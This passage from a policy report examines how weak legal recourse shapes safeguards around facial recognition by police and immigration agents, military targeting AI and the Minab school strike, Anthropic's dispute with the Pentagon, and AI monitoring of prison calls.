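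Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September, A&E reports, and the city has declined to comment. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She may find it difficult to win because the police, prosecutor and judge can each blame somebody else. FindLaw points out that a prosecutor sought the arrest warrant and a judge approved it, and that her attempt to contest extradition explains part of her time in jail.

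Williams, Dillon and Lipps all sued police officers and cities, but not the company that made the software. Their lawsuits therefore put pressure on police to change how they use a match, but very little on the company to make the model more accurate.

### What immigration agents see

According to Cox, Mobile Fortify searches several federal databases and shows the agent biographical details, including whether the person has been ordered removed from the country. It can also scan fingerprints. Illinois and Chicago allege in their complaint in *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026) that agents used the app more than 100,000 times between about June 2025 and January 2026, or roughly 450 times a day. The department has not published an error rate. If 1% of those scans identified the wrong person, more than 1,000 scans were wrong.

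The app apparently gives agents no way to tell a strong match from a weak one. In the Oregon case, the woman was in handcuffs and looking down, so agents had to move her to get a picture. WIRED reported that the official testified that the app did not show a confidence score. Without a score, an agent has to compare the two faces by eye, and the ACLU says in its complaint in the Florida case that even professional examiners are wrong about 30% of the time on simulated tasks. The ACLU also argues there that a score can mislead people, but the agency could at least base a rule on one.

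ICE's statement that a match is "definitive" gives a match much more weight than any of the police rules do. Even the minimal policy in Jacksonville Beach called a match a lead.

In a February 2025 privacy analysis quoted in the Illinois complaint, the Department of Homeland Security said that agents do not know whether someone is a citizen when they first meet them, and that the app helps them find out. The app is meant to identify people whom the government can deport, though the department acknowledges that agents will also scan citizens. The department keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years. It has also told reporters that the app is lawful and uses a deliberately high matching threshold. The claim of a high threshold is hard to reconcile with one woman matching two other people, and outsiders can't check it without knowing the threshold.

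A correct match can help the person scanned. Agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen who was walking home from the gym without identification, and put him in their car. According to the complaint, they accepted that he was a citizen only after scanning his face. But an agency that relies on the app to clear people will also rely on it when the app is wrong.

CBP has been much more careful with airline passengers. It spent several years testing face matching at airports and other points of entry, and in 2018 it published a 49-page assessment of the privacy risks. Citizens could decline, and CBP kept their pictures only until it had confirmed who they were. The matching is also easier at a departure gate, because the system can compare a passenger facing the camera with the few hundred people booked on the flight.

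Passengers have no better legal claims against CBP than people its agents scan on the street, so legal recourse cannot explain why the agency treated the two groups so differently. Passengers have more political influence, and airlines would complain if a faulty system delayed their flights. The administration had also changed by the time Mobile Fortify appeared.

### The directive that disappeared

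In September 2023 the department issued Directive 026-11, which set rules for all its uses of face recognition. It required thorough testing for bias and prohibited law enforcement action based only on a match. Citizens could opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement. The department's privacy, civil rights and technology offices had to review every new and existing use. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit against the department, says the directive also banned "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring".

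The department withdrew the directive and removed it from its website in February 2025, within about a month of President Trump taking office. The privacy analysis for Mobile Fortify dates from the same month. The directive would have barred agents from treating a match as definitive and required the civil rights office to review the app before agents used it.

The department's withdrawal of its rules is strong evidence that politics can change safeguards even when legal recourse stays the same. The Supreme Court had blocked most new damages claims against federal agents in 2022, so people the department misidentified had about the same weak rights when it adopted the rules as when it dropped them. The obvious difference between those two times is the change of president. The rules may have worked less well in practice than as written, but the lack of recourse did not stop the department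 from writing them.

The difference in legal recourse may help explain why the department could drop the directive's rules so easily. The directive was an internal policy, and the department removed it without a public explanation. A new Detroit mayor could not drop the Williams settlement in the same way, because a court can enforce it until 2028.

### Who is suing over the scans

The judge dismissed Illinois and Chicago's lawsuit without ruling on whether the scans are legal. Many of the agents had left Illinois before the lawsuit began, which the judge wrote left only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct", Miller reports. She said she did not condone the agents' actions and suggested a narrower complaint about policies still in force. An agency that moves its agents from city to city can therefore be difficult to sue, even for a state government. Minnesota has brought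 a parallel case, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

EPIC sued in July 2026 together with three citizens who had watched immigration agents at work. They allege that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) secretly collects records on observers and protesters, violating the Privacy Act and the First Amendment. One of the three, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent told her that he had "facial recognition". Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* describes a class action by observers in Maine with similar allegations.

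These plaintiffs are mostly governments, a nonprofit and people who have little reason to fear deportation. An immigrant whom the app has misidentified has more at stake but is much less able to sue. The observers' lawsuits would help him only indirectly. If they win, the department may have to stop keeping records on protesters, but that would not make the app's matches more accurate. EPIC does list the withdrawal of the 2023 directive among the plaintiffs' injuries, so a victory might restore some of the directive's limits.

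### The complaint offices

People who cannot sue can still complain, but the department has cut the offices that handled their complaints. Its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties shrank from 147 staff to about 40. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman, which looked into problems at detention centres, shrank from 118 staff to 5 and then closed in May 2026. The department now accepts complaints only in English and online, which excludes many of the people it detains. It directly investigates 3% of complaints, down from 20%.

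When the department announced the cuts in March 2025, it said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement with bureaucratic hurdles and acted as "internal adversaries". Some of their work may well have been slow or duplicated the work of others. But an office that investigates wrongful detentions is bound to slow some operations if it does its job.

Deaths in immigration custody have risen since the cuts. The government replies that it has been holding a record number of people. This could reasonably explain the rise, because more detainees would mean more deaths even if conditions stayed the same. The number of deaths per detainee is a better measure. A rise in that rate would weaken the government's explanation, but it would not prove that closing the ombudsman's office caused deaths, since crowding alone could make detention more dangerous.

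The department's civil rights office, now lost, took complaints from people outside the department. Under the 2023 directive, it was also one of the offices that reviewed face matching from inside. The department will hear of fewer bad matches now that people have fewer ways to complain.

### Recourse or enforcement policy

| | Detroit police since 2024 | Jacksonville Beach police in 2024 | CBP at airports before 2025 | Agents using Mobile Fortify |
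|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a misidentified person can sue for damages | Officers and the city | Officers and the city | Usually only the government | Usually only the government |
| What the rules say about a match | No arrest without independent evidence | A lead, with no specific checks before an arrest | Citizens can decline the scan | "Definitive", according to ICE |
| Who can enforce the rules | A federal court | The department | The agency | The agency |

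Police now have better safeguards than immigration agents, as the theory predicts. The theory fits the rest of the comparison less well, because Jacksonville Beach had vague rules even though it could be sued, and the Department of Homeland Security had detailed rules until 2025 despite being hard to sue. Enforcement policy probably explains most of today's gap. The administration wanted many more deportations, and within a few months it had removed the limits on face recognition and most of the staff who might have objected.

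The right to sue seems to matter most after a city has made a mistake. Williams's lawsuit gave Detroit specific rules that the city cannot quietly abandon. Lawsuits have done less to make other cities act before they make mistakes of their own. Legislators can also write such rules without a lawsuit. Indiana, like Detroit, now prohibits arrests based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup.

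Criminal courts also complicate the comparison. The police usually need a prosecutor to take up their case, and a defendant who can't afford a lawyer gets one at public expense. People facing deportation have no such right. Some bad police matches are discovered because somebody has to defend the accused, whether or not the accused could sue. We also know of the 15 wrongful arrests partly because of lawsuits and press coverage, so we shouldn't compare that number with the handful of known errors by Mobile Fortify.

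ICE's plan to give local police a face-scanning app could provide a better test. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the app would search hundreds of millions of images to check someone's immigration status. Nate Wessler of the ACLU called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and said it ignored the harm that thousands of local officers could do with a flawed app. Under federal law, local officers whom ICE has authorised to enforce immigration law count as federal officers when someone sues them over that work. The same officer might therefore search the state's database for a robbery suspect, with the city open to a lawsuit, and an hour later use ICE's app with much more legal protection. If officers checked matches less carefully with ICE's app, politics would be a weaker explanation for the difference than it is now, although ICE's instructions might still differ from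 the city's.

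## Investigations and audits: military AI and harm to civilians

Armies have good reason to buy weapons that work. A missile that misses wastes money and lets the target escape, and one that falls short can kill the soldiers it was meant to help. An army has less reason to worry about a missile that works perfectly but hits the wrong building abroad, where victims can rarely claim damages. If the lack of legal recourse determines what an army spends on safety, we should expect it to keep paying for tests of whether weapons work and to spend less on preventing civilian harm. In 2025, however, the US Department of Defense cut both weapons testing and civilian harm prevention.

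### The weapons-testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. That would be about $3 million for each post he cut, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, probably from the contractors whose support he also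 ended.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now oversee more programmes, programmes in fields they don't know, or both. They think troops are more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stopped contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

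The office's workload figures support what its remaining staff said about the damage, although people who have just lost most of their colleagues have some reason to stress it. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the office's posts fell much faster, so the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two to almost six. Some programmes left the list for routine reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, while the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

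In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a Pentagon fast track that skips many of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cuts cannot fully explain the low number, because the office's formal mandate does not cover the fast track. But the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes. Its staff told GAO they worried that the armed services might use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for ordinary programmes.

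Hegseth defended the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a reasonable argument about troops, since a weapon that arrives five years late can't protect them in the meantime. It applies much less to civilians near a target, who bear the risk of an untested weapon and seldom benefit from its arriving sooner.

The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but it has also become more secretive. In August it removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

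These cuts show that even an army's interest in protecting its own soldiers may not save a testing budget when its political leaders want speed. They aren't evidence of how an army treats people who can sue, because American troops cannot sue the government over a faulty weapon either.

### The civilian harm programme

The Pentagon adopted a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. It placed specialists in the military's regional commands to study who lived and worked around likely targets. Some acted as a "red team" to argue against a proposed strike. The programme cost an estimated $80 million a year, about a hundredth of 1% of the defence budget.

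Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the country's top commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. None wanted to abolish it. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, asked to keep all 16 of its specialists. Its leaders warned in a memo that cutting them would increase the risk of "target misidentification" and make American attacks less efficient.

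The commanders were worried about wasting bombs on the wrong buildings and about civilian deaths helping the enemy recruit, not about lawsuits. But Hegseth overruled them. By the time the war with Iran began in February 2026, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had one specialist left, although it had said it needed at least nine.

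In its annual report, the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries from American airstrikes on Yemen in spring 2025. We can't tell how many of these casualties a fully staffed programme would have prevented.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the programme's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. Some of the problems began before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each task. A database of civilian harm was still unusable when staff tested it. In February 2025, officials proposed shrinking or abolishing parts of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but by then the Army had stopped paying for the database, the committee had stopped meeting and many specialists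 had left or moved to other jobs.

The Inspector General also found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, had not set a standard for how certain intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required it only to standardise the terms for describing certainty, but shared terms do not determine how much certainty a strike needs. Setting that level is much like setting the threshold for flagging fraud, except that a false positive can kill someone.

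Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Inspector General concluded that the department might not be complying with its own policy and recommended a plan to fix this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the plan was unnecessary because the department had appointed the official the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. Wes Bryant, one of more than 30 people the department pushed out of the centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre still existed mostly so that Hegseth's team could claim to be following the law. He said it had "little to no influence" on operations.

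The missing right to sue matters here because the Inspector General can only make recommendations, and a civilian in Yemen probably could not ask an American court to enforce either law. By contrast, a judge can enforce Detroit's rules on face recognition. Congress can still press the Pentagon through hearings and budgets, but only if its members care enough about foreign civilians to do so.

In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, which amounts to roughly the 65% cut that nine commanders had chosen more than a year earlier. Several officials told ProPublica that the same commanders supported the proposal. In August it was still a proposal, though officials thought a partial revival might come soon.

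| | Weapons-testing office | Civilian harm programme |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it mainly protects | American troops and taxpayers | Civilians abroad |
| Staff before the cuts | 126 posts, 106 of them filled | Just under 200 people |
| Lowest reported level | 30 posts | About two dozen people |
| Partial recovery | 45 posts by January 2026 | 70 posts proposed in April 2026 |

Both offices lost most of their staff, although the civilian programme lost a larger share and has taken longer to recover. This fits the prediction that an army will protect its own people first. But with only two offices to compare, the difference could have other causes. For example, Hegseth objected to the testing office because he thought it slowed things down, whereas he considered the concern for civilians "woke".

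### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 deaths in a July letter, and Iranian state media reported 182, according to KEYT.

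Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. An official told CNN the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials wanted to wait until after the midterm elections. Most public information about the investigation therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously.

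The mistake began with an outdated entry in the official American target database, which still listed the school building as part of a military site. In satellite images from 2013, the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard share one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes.

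In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

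CNN's sources said officials had ignored warnings about outdated target data before the war. Commanders can also ask for vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether this review included vetting.

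Testing the missiles would not have prevented any of this. As far as anyone has reported, they hit the targets the planners had aimed at.

### What the AI did

The Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence from many sources on a digital map and helps planners find and process targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). The data company Palantir is the main vendor, and its contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025.

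According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school for attack on the first day because military records still described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The remaining civilian harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike.

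The role of Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven, is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven with Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* similarly reported that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school. It isn't publicly known whether Claude processed anything about this building, whether Maven warned anyone that the record was old, or who approved the strike.

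Officials who spoke to The New York Times thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. They have a good case, because the record was wrong for about a decade, several people had a chance to fix it, and Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target. An army can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners using outdated maps had identified the wrong building as their target, and the target databases did not show where the embassy was.

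Their explanation leaves out the effect of speed. Suppose a specialist needs one hour to check whether civilians use a building. Checking 1,000 targets would take one person 125 working days and a team of 16 about eight days. Software that produces the list in minutes does not shorten that check, so commanders must either wait or strike targets that nobody has checked properly. An article in Defense One (2026) similarly argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step.

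The cuts probably removed one chance to catch the error rather than causing it. A full team at Central Command might have caught it, especially if the team had started with sites next to schools and hospitals. But nobody corrected the record in 2024 either, when the programme was close to full strength.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. Planners also use more public information and refresh their target lists before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official database, so a wrong entry can reappear.

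No court ordered these changes, and no lawsuit seems to have prompted them. Central Command had just killed many children by mistake and was facing questions from Congress and reporters around the world. Bad publicity can evidently lead to investment in safety, at least when the victims are schoolchildren and the strike is among the deadliest American mistakes in decades. An error that kills one family in a remote village would attract much less attention.

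The changes also took less than seven months, so technical difficulty hardly explains why at least some of them weren't made earlier. Experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for human review. As with the averaging error in Michigan, the lack of legal recourse is a weak explanation for skipping such an easy check. Haste, neglect of old databases, or commanders' failure to realise how bad the data was would explain it better.

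### Who pays when targeting fails

A military buyer usually writes the requirements for a system with the commands that will use it. The vendor tests its product against those requirements, and military testers then try it under more realistic conditions. The independent testing office oversees programmes on its list. Rules that treat testing as a single stage before delivery don't suit software like Maven, which changes all the time. In a separate review of how the Pentagon tests weapons, GAO recommended involving testers when officials plan a purchase, testing repeatedly and collecting users' opinions throughout. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

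The Pentagon has stricter rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Those rules largely don't cover a platform that recommends targets to a person, even if the person has only a minute to consider each one. If a contract rewards the vendor for faster target lists and doesn't mention old records, the vendor has a strong incentive to work on speed.

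When a missile fails to explode, its buyer notices and can demand a repair or choose another supplier. But the vendor of targeting software may have delivered exactly what its contract required even if a well-aimed missile hits a school. The victims' families might receive condolence payments. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these worldwide, which would come to about $19,000 for each person killed in Minab if the whole amount went there. The money would come from the Pentagon's budget, not from Palantir.

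*Hencely v. Fluor* makes it somewhat easier to sue a military contractor that broke its instructions. But an Iranian family would first have to find out what the Maven contract says about checking data, and those terms may well be secret.

Palantir's position improved after the strike. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported on a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. Officials had probably been planning this for some time, and the old record was not Palantir's fault. But when a vendor's main customer commits to long-term funding so soon after such a mistake, the vendor has little financial reason to fear another one.

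### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A vendor may limit how a buyer uses its product even when nobody is likely to sue. Anthropic had agreed to supply the Pentagon with Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million, but it prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

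Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. He also said that military decisions belong to the government, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either thing Anthropic had prohibited, and that a private company should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, later said it had been a shock to discover how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic (Ma, 2026, *Fortune*). His concern is understandable, because software that refuses an instruction during an operation could get soldiers killed.

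On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Agencies had up to six months to phase out Claude, so it was still part of Maven when the war began. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued in March, and within weeks a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

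Fear of liability is a poor explanation for Anthropic's limits. The people most at risk from an autonomous weapon abroad could hardly ever sue, and the contractor defence might have protected the company if it had followed orders. Anthropic may have acted on principle, or to keep the trust of its employees and other customers, and these motives are hard to separate. Employee protests had already led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018.

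In both cases the Pentagon found another vendor. Palantir took over from Google, and when Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI was ready to replace it. One vendor's restraint therefore does little to protect civilians unless its competitors show the same restraint or the buyer has no good alternative. The dispute also showed other vendors that the government may punish a company for insisting on limits.

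Anthropic's limits would not have helped the children in Minab. The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans, and the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not apply to a strike a person had approved. Anthropic could take its complaint about the Pentagon to an American judge within days, which the families in Minab could not do.

### Immunity or oversight

The government's immunity for combat and for harm abroad did not change between 2022 and 2026. In that time the Pentagon built a programme to protect civilians, dismantled most of it and then considered rebuilding a third of it. As with the withdrawn directive on face recognition, politics explains these changes much better than immunity does, and the desire for speed helps to explain the cuts in weapons testing. The civilian harm programme lost almost nine-tenths of its staff although no one lost a legal right, whereas immunity cut spending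 in military hospitals by about 5%.

Immunity may still explain why civilian protection was so small and easy to cut. An agency that expected to compensate every family it harmed by mistake would have had a financial reason to keep a programme that cost $80 million a year. At $1 million per death, compensation for the 153 civilians killed in Yemen would have cost $153 million, nearly twice the programme's annual budget. But the programme would have saved the Pentagon money only if it prevented at least half of those deaths and the compensation came out of the Pentagon's own budget. If the Treasury paid, Hegseth might have made the same decision.

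Courts might have made more difference by forcing the Pentagon to disclose what it knew. A lawsuit over Minab might have revealed the missed note and the warnings about old data, although the government would probably have claimed that much of the evidence was secret. Disclosure would have helped least with the staff cuts, because Central Command had already told Hegseth in writing that the cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

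## Interviews and case reports: AI in prisons

In American prisons, the people under surveillance often help pay for it. A prison or jail typically contracts with one company for phone calls, messages and tablets. Prisoners and their families pay that company for each call and message, and the company also sells tools to the prison for monitoring what they say.

### Customers who cannot switch

Two companies, Securus and ViaPath, hold about 80% of the prison phone market, according to Filter's *First Analysis of Free Prison Phone Calls Shows They Reduce Violence*. Prisoners can't switch from one to the other, because the prison chooses the company. The campaign group Prison Policy Initiative (2024) says that counties and states pick the company that offers them the highest commission, which is a share of what callers pay. A company can therefore win a contract by charging families more and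 giving the jail part of the difference. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, banned most commissions in 2024, postponed the ban the next year, and then set a new date for it.

Polinsky and Shavell expected firms to protect their customers for fear of losing sales. Prisoners are customers, but they can withhold their money only by not calling home. The prison can change companies, but much of the burden then falls on prisoners. Quandt (2026), in *Incarcerated People Lose Treasured Media When Prisons Change Tablet Contracts*, reports that they lose music and games they have bought, as well as emails and photographs from relatives, without compensation.

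### What happens when a prisoner reports a fault

Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, taught in local prisons and noticed how badly the messaging systems worked. *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues, 2026) draws on four focus groups and five individual interviews, each about an hour long, with 12 former prisoners and 5 relatives of current or former prisoners in the Puget Sound region of Washington State. The study covers tablets, kiosks and messaging, not AI, but the same companies sell both and the same prisons handle complaints about both.

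Every participant raised the high prices and poor usability without being asked. One former prisoner said that a message cost 50 cents and that prison jobs paid about 18 to 21 cents an hour. At those rates, one message a day takes 71 to 83 hours of work a month. In UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026), Eiger said that users pay even if the message never arrives. Participants also described buying new tablets when old ones broke and paying to resend messages that staff had blocked. In the care model, a company that nobody can sue saves money by ignoring faults, and in prisons it may also earn money from them.

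Staff screen prisoners' messages, and some arrive days late or not at all, without notice to the sender. A prisoner who gets no reply often can't tell whether the software failed, an officer blocked the message or his wife didn't answer, so he has no clear fault to report.

Those who did complain did not get their problems solved. One described ending up "completely defeated", with nobody accountable. Another, whom the prison had cut off from family, sent complaints and then learned that there was no appeal against the decision. The Daily Herald's *Cost-saving prison phone switch hits 'road bumps' in Monroe, elsewhere* describes Bryan Powers, a prisoner in Walla Walla whose relatives could not hear him when he called from his tablet. He received five replacements, all with the same problem, so whoever handled his reports had evidently not found the cause.

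The interviews contain no direct account of reprisal for a complaint. The closest is a former prisoner's remark that officers are more likely to listen to the calls of someone they dislike, and that "there is no recourse". In the Prison and Jail Innovation Lab's *The New Panopticon*, a prisoner's sibling describes constantly fearing retaliation against the prisoner, because officials can go back to their conversations at any time. That fear could keep people quiet even if reprisals are rare.

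Seventeen people from one region can't show how common any of this is. Eiger and her colleagues recruited them through advocacy groups and then through participants' acquaintances, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. They interviewed no one still in prison, to avoid putting prisoners at risk. They also interviewed no staff or company employees, who might have had good reasons for blocking some of the messages.

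### What the companies advertise

For a second study, Eiger went to a September 2025 trade show where companies sell to prisons and police. *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration* (Eiger, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 122 products of 11 types, using brochures from 53 companies at the show and the companies' websites. The catalogue covers what companies advertise, which may differ from what the products do, and it leaves out well-known companies that had no stand there, such as Palantir.

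One product, Aida, is a chatbot that interviews people entering a prison, sometimes in a transparent booth barely tall enough to stand in. The interview helps determine a person's housing, supervision and access to courses. Aida compares the answers with "known data" to check that they are consistent, and it flags people at risk of suicide. Eiger and colleagues could not find out which AI models it uses, or whether a person makes the final decision. They add that prisons often respond to signs of suicide risk with solitary confinement. If prisoners know this, many will hide suicidal thoughts, and the interview will miss people who are at risk.

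Many of these products are sold only to prisons and police, so independent researchers cannot buy and test them. LEO Technologies advertises "non-biased" language processing in Verus, its call-monitoring system, but doesn't publish enough information for anyone to check this claim. A prison could demand a test before signing the contract, but it has little reason to do so if prisoners are the ones harmed by errors.

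### AI that listens to calls

In 2023, Securus began building AI models from its recordings of prisoners' calls. It built one from seven years of calls in Texas prisons and has tested a broader one at places it will not name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models scan calls, texts and emails for signs that someone is planning a crime, and staff decide whether to act. Bianca Tylek of the campaign group Worth Rises objects that Securus charges prisoners for the calls but does not pay them for using their data.

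Verus transcribes speech with Amazon's software and flags passages that might interest investigators. Eiger and colleagues note that Reuters found it had flagged the Spanish word for "lawyer" and conversations about detention facilities covering up COVID-19 outbreaks. The phone is one of the few ways for news of harm to leave a prison, and a system that alerts staff when prisoners talk about misconduct could close that channel.

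Lawyers can sue more easily than their imprisoned clients, so lawsuits over recordings of their confidential calls are a rough test of whether litigation restrains a vendor. Several lawsuits have accused Securus of recording such calls. Securus has settled some of them and denies recording the calls on purpose, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*. It isn't clear how much the company then spent on preventing such recordings. Securus doesn't seem to have lost many customers over the settlements. Prisons kept buying monitoring tools, and New York City was preparing to renew its Securus contract in May 2026, according to the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026).

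### Who pays for the monitoring

In 2024 the FCC capped calls from state prisons at 6 cents a minute. In October 2025 it raised the cap to 11 cents. For a family that talks for 15 minutes a day, the maximum monthly bill rises from $27 to $49.50. The new caps in the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) include all the safety and security costs that companies reported, so callers can end up paying for the software that monitors them. The caps also include up to 2 cents a minute for the prison's own costs.

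The FCC (2025) said in its announcement that the 2024 rules had created unacceptable safety risks and made calls less available. The law requires the FCC to consider the cost of necessary security, but Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* says that neither the companies nor the FCC published data to support the claims about security costs. The nonprofit Direct Action for Rights and Equality has asked a federal court to review the decision.

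A regulator can in theory replace missing lawsuits, but this one was regulating prices. It divided the companies' costs by the minutes they billed, which doesn't measure whether the monitoring flags the right people.

### When the software is wrong

LEO launched a voice-matching product in July 2026. Prisoners enter a personal identification number (PIN) to make a call, and some use other people's numbers. The software builds a voice profile of each prisoner and alerts staff when the voice on a call doesn't match the PIN. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* points out that a match could affect discipline, housing or a criminal investigation.

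There seems to be no published accuracy test of LEO's voice matching on prison calls, or of Securus's new models. S.T.O.P.'s *This Call Will Be Recorded, Monitored, and Used Against You* warns that such tools misidentify and mishear speakers, especially Black and Latino men, but its summary gives no error rates. The best-known figures come from outside prisons. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested speech software from five companies, including Amazon, and found that it got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech software has improved a great deal since, but a call from a noisy cell block is harder to transcribe than a recorded interview.

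Even an accurate system could produce more false alerts than correct ones. Verus monitored 2.5 million calls during a one-year pilot in Suffolk County, New York. If 1% of that many calls used someone else's PIN, a voice-matching system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 22,500 correct alerts and 24,750 false ones, or about 130 alerts a day.

According to LEO's press release, qualified staff review every finding before anyone acts on it. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) reports that LEO's product page instead emphasises instant searches for a voice across all conversations. Both can be true, but a prison that buys the software because it is short of staff may not review 130 alerts a day very carefully. In Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), a LEO executive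 said that earlier tools had for years been "too expensive and too unreliable". He was promoting a replacement, but if he is right, those tools stayed on the market despite being unreliable.

Neither LEO nor Securus seems to have described a way for a prisoner to challenge an alert. He would probably have to do it at a disciplinary hearing or through the prison's grievance process. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a prison needs only "some evidence" to take away time that a prisoner has earned off his sentence. A voice match might well meet that standard. To rebut it, he would want the recording, the similarity score and an expert, and he is unlikely to get all three. An officer who knows his voice could easily check the match by listening to the call, though this might not happen.

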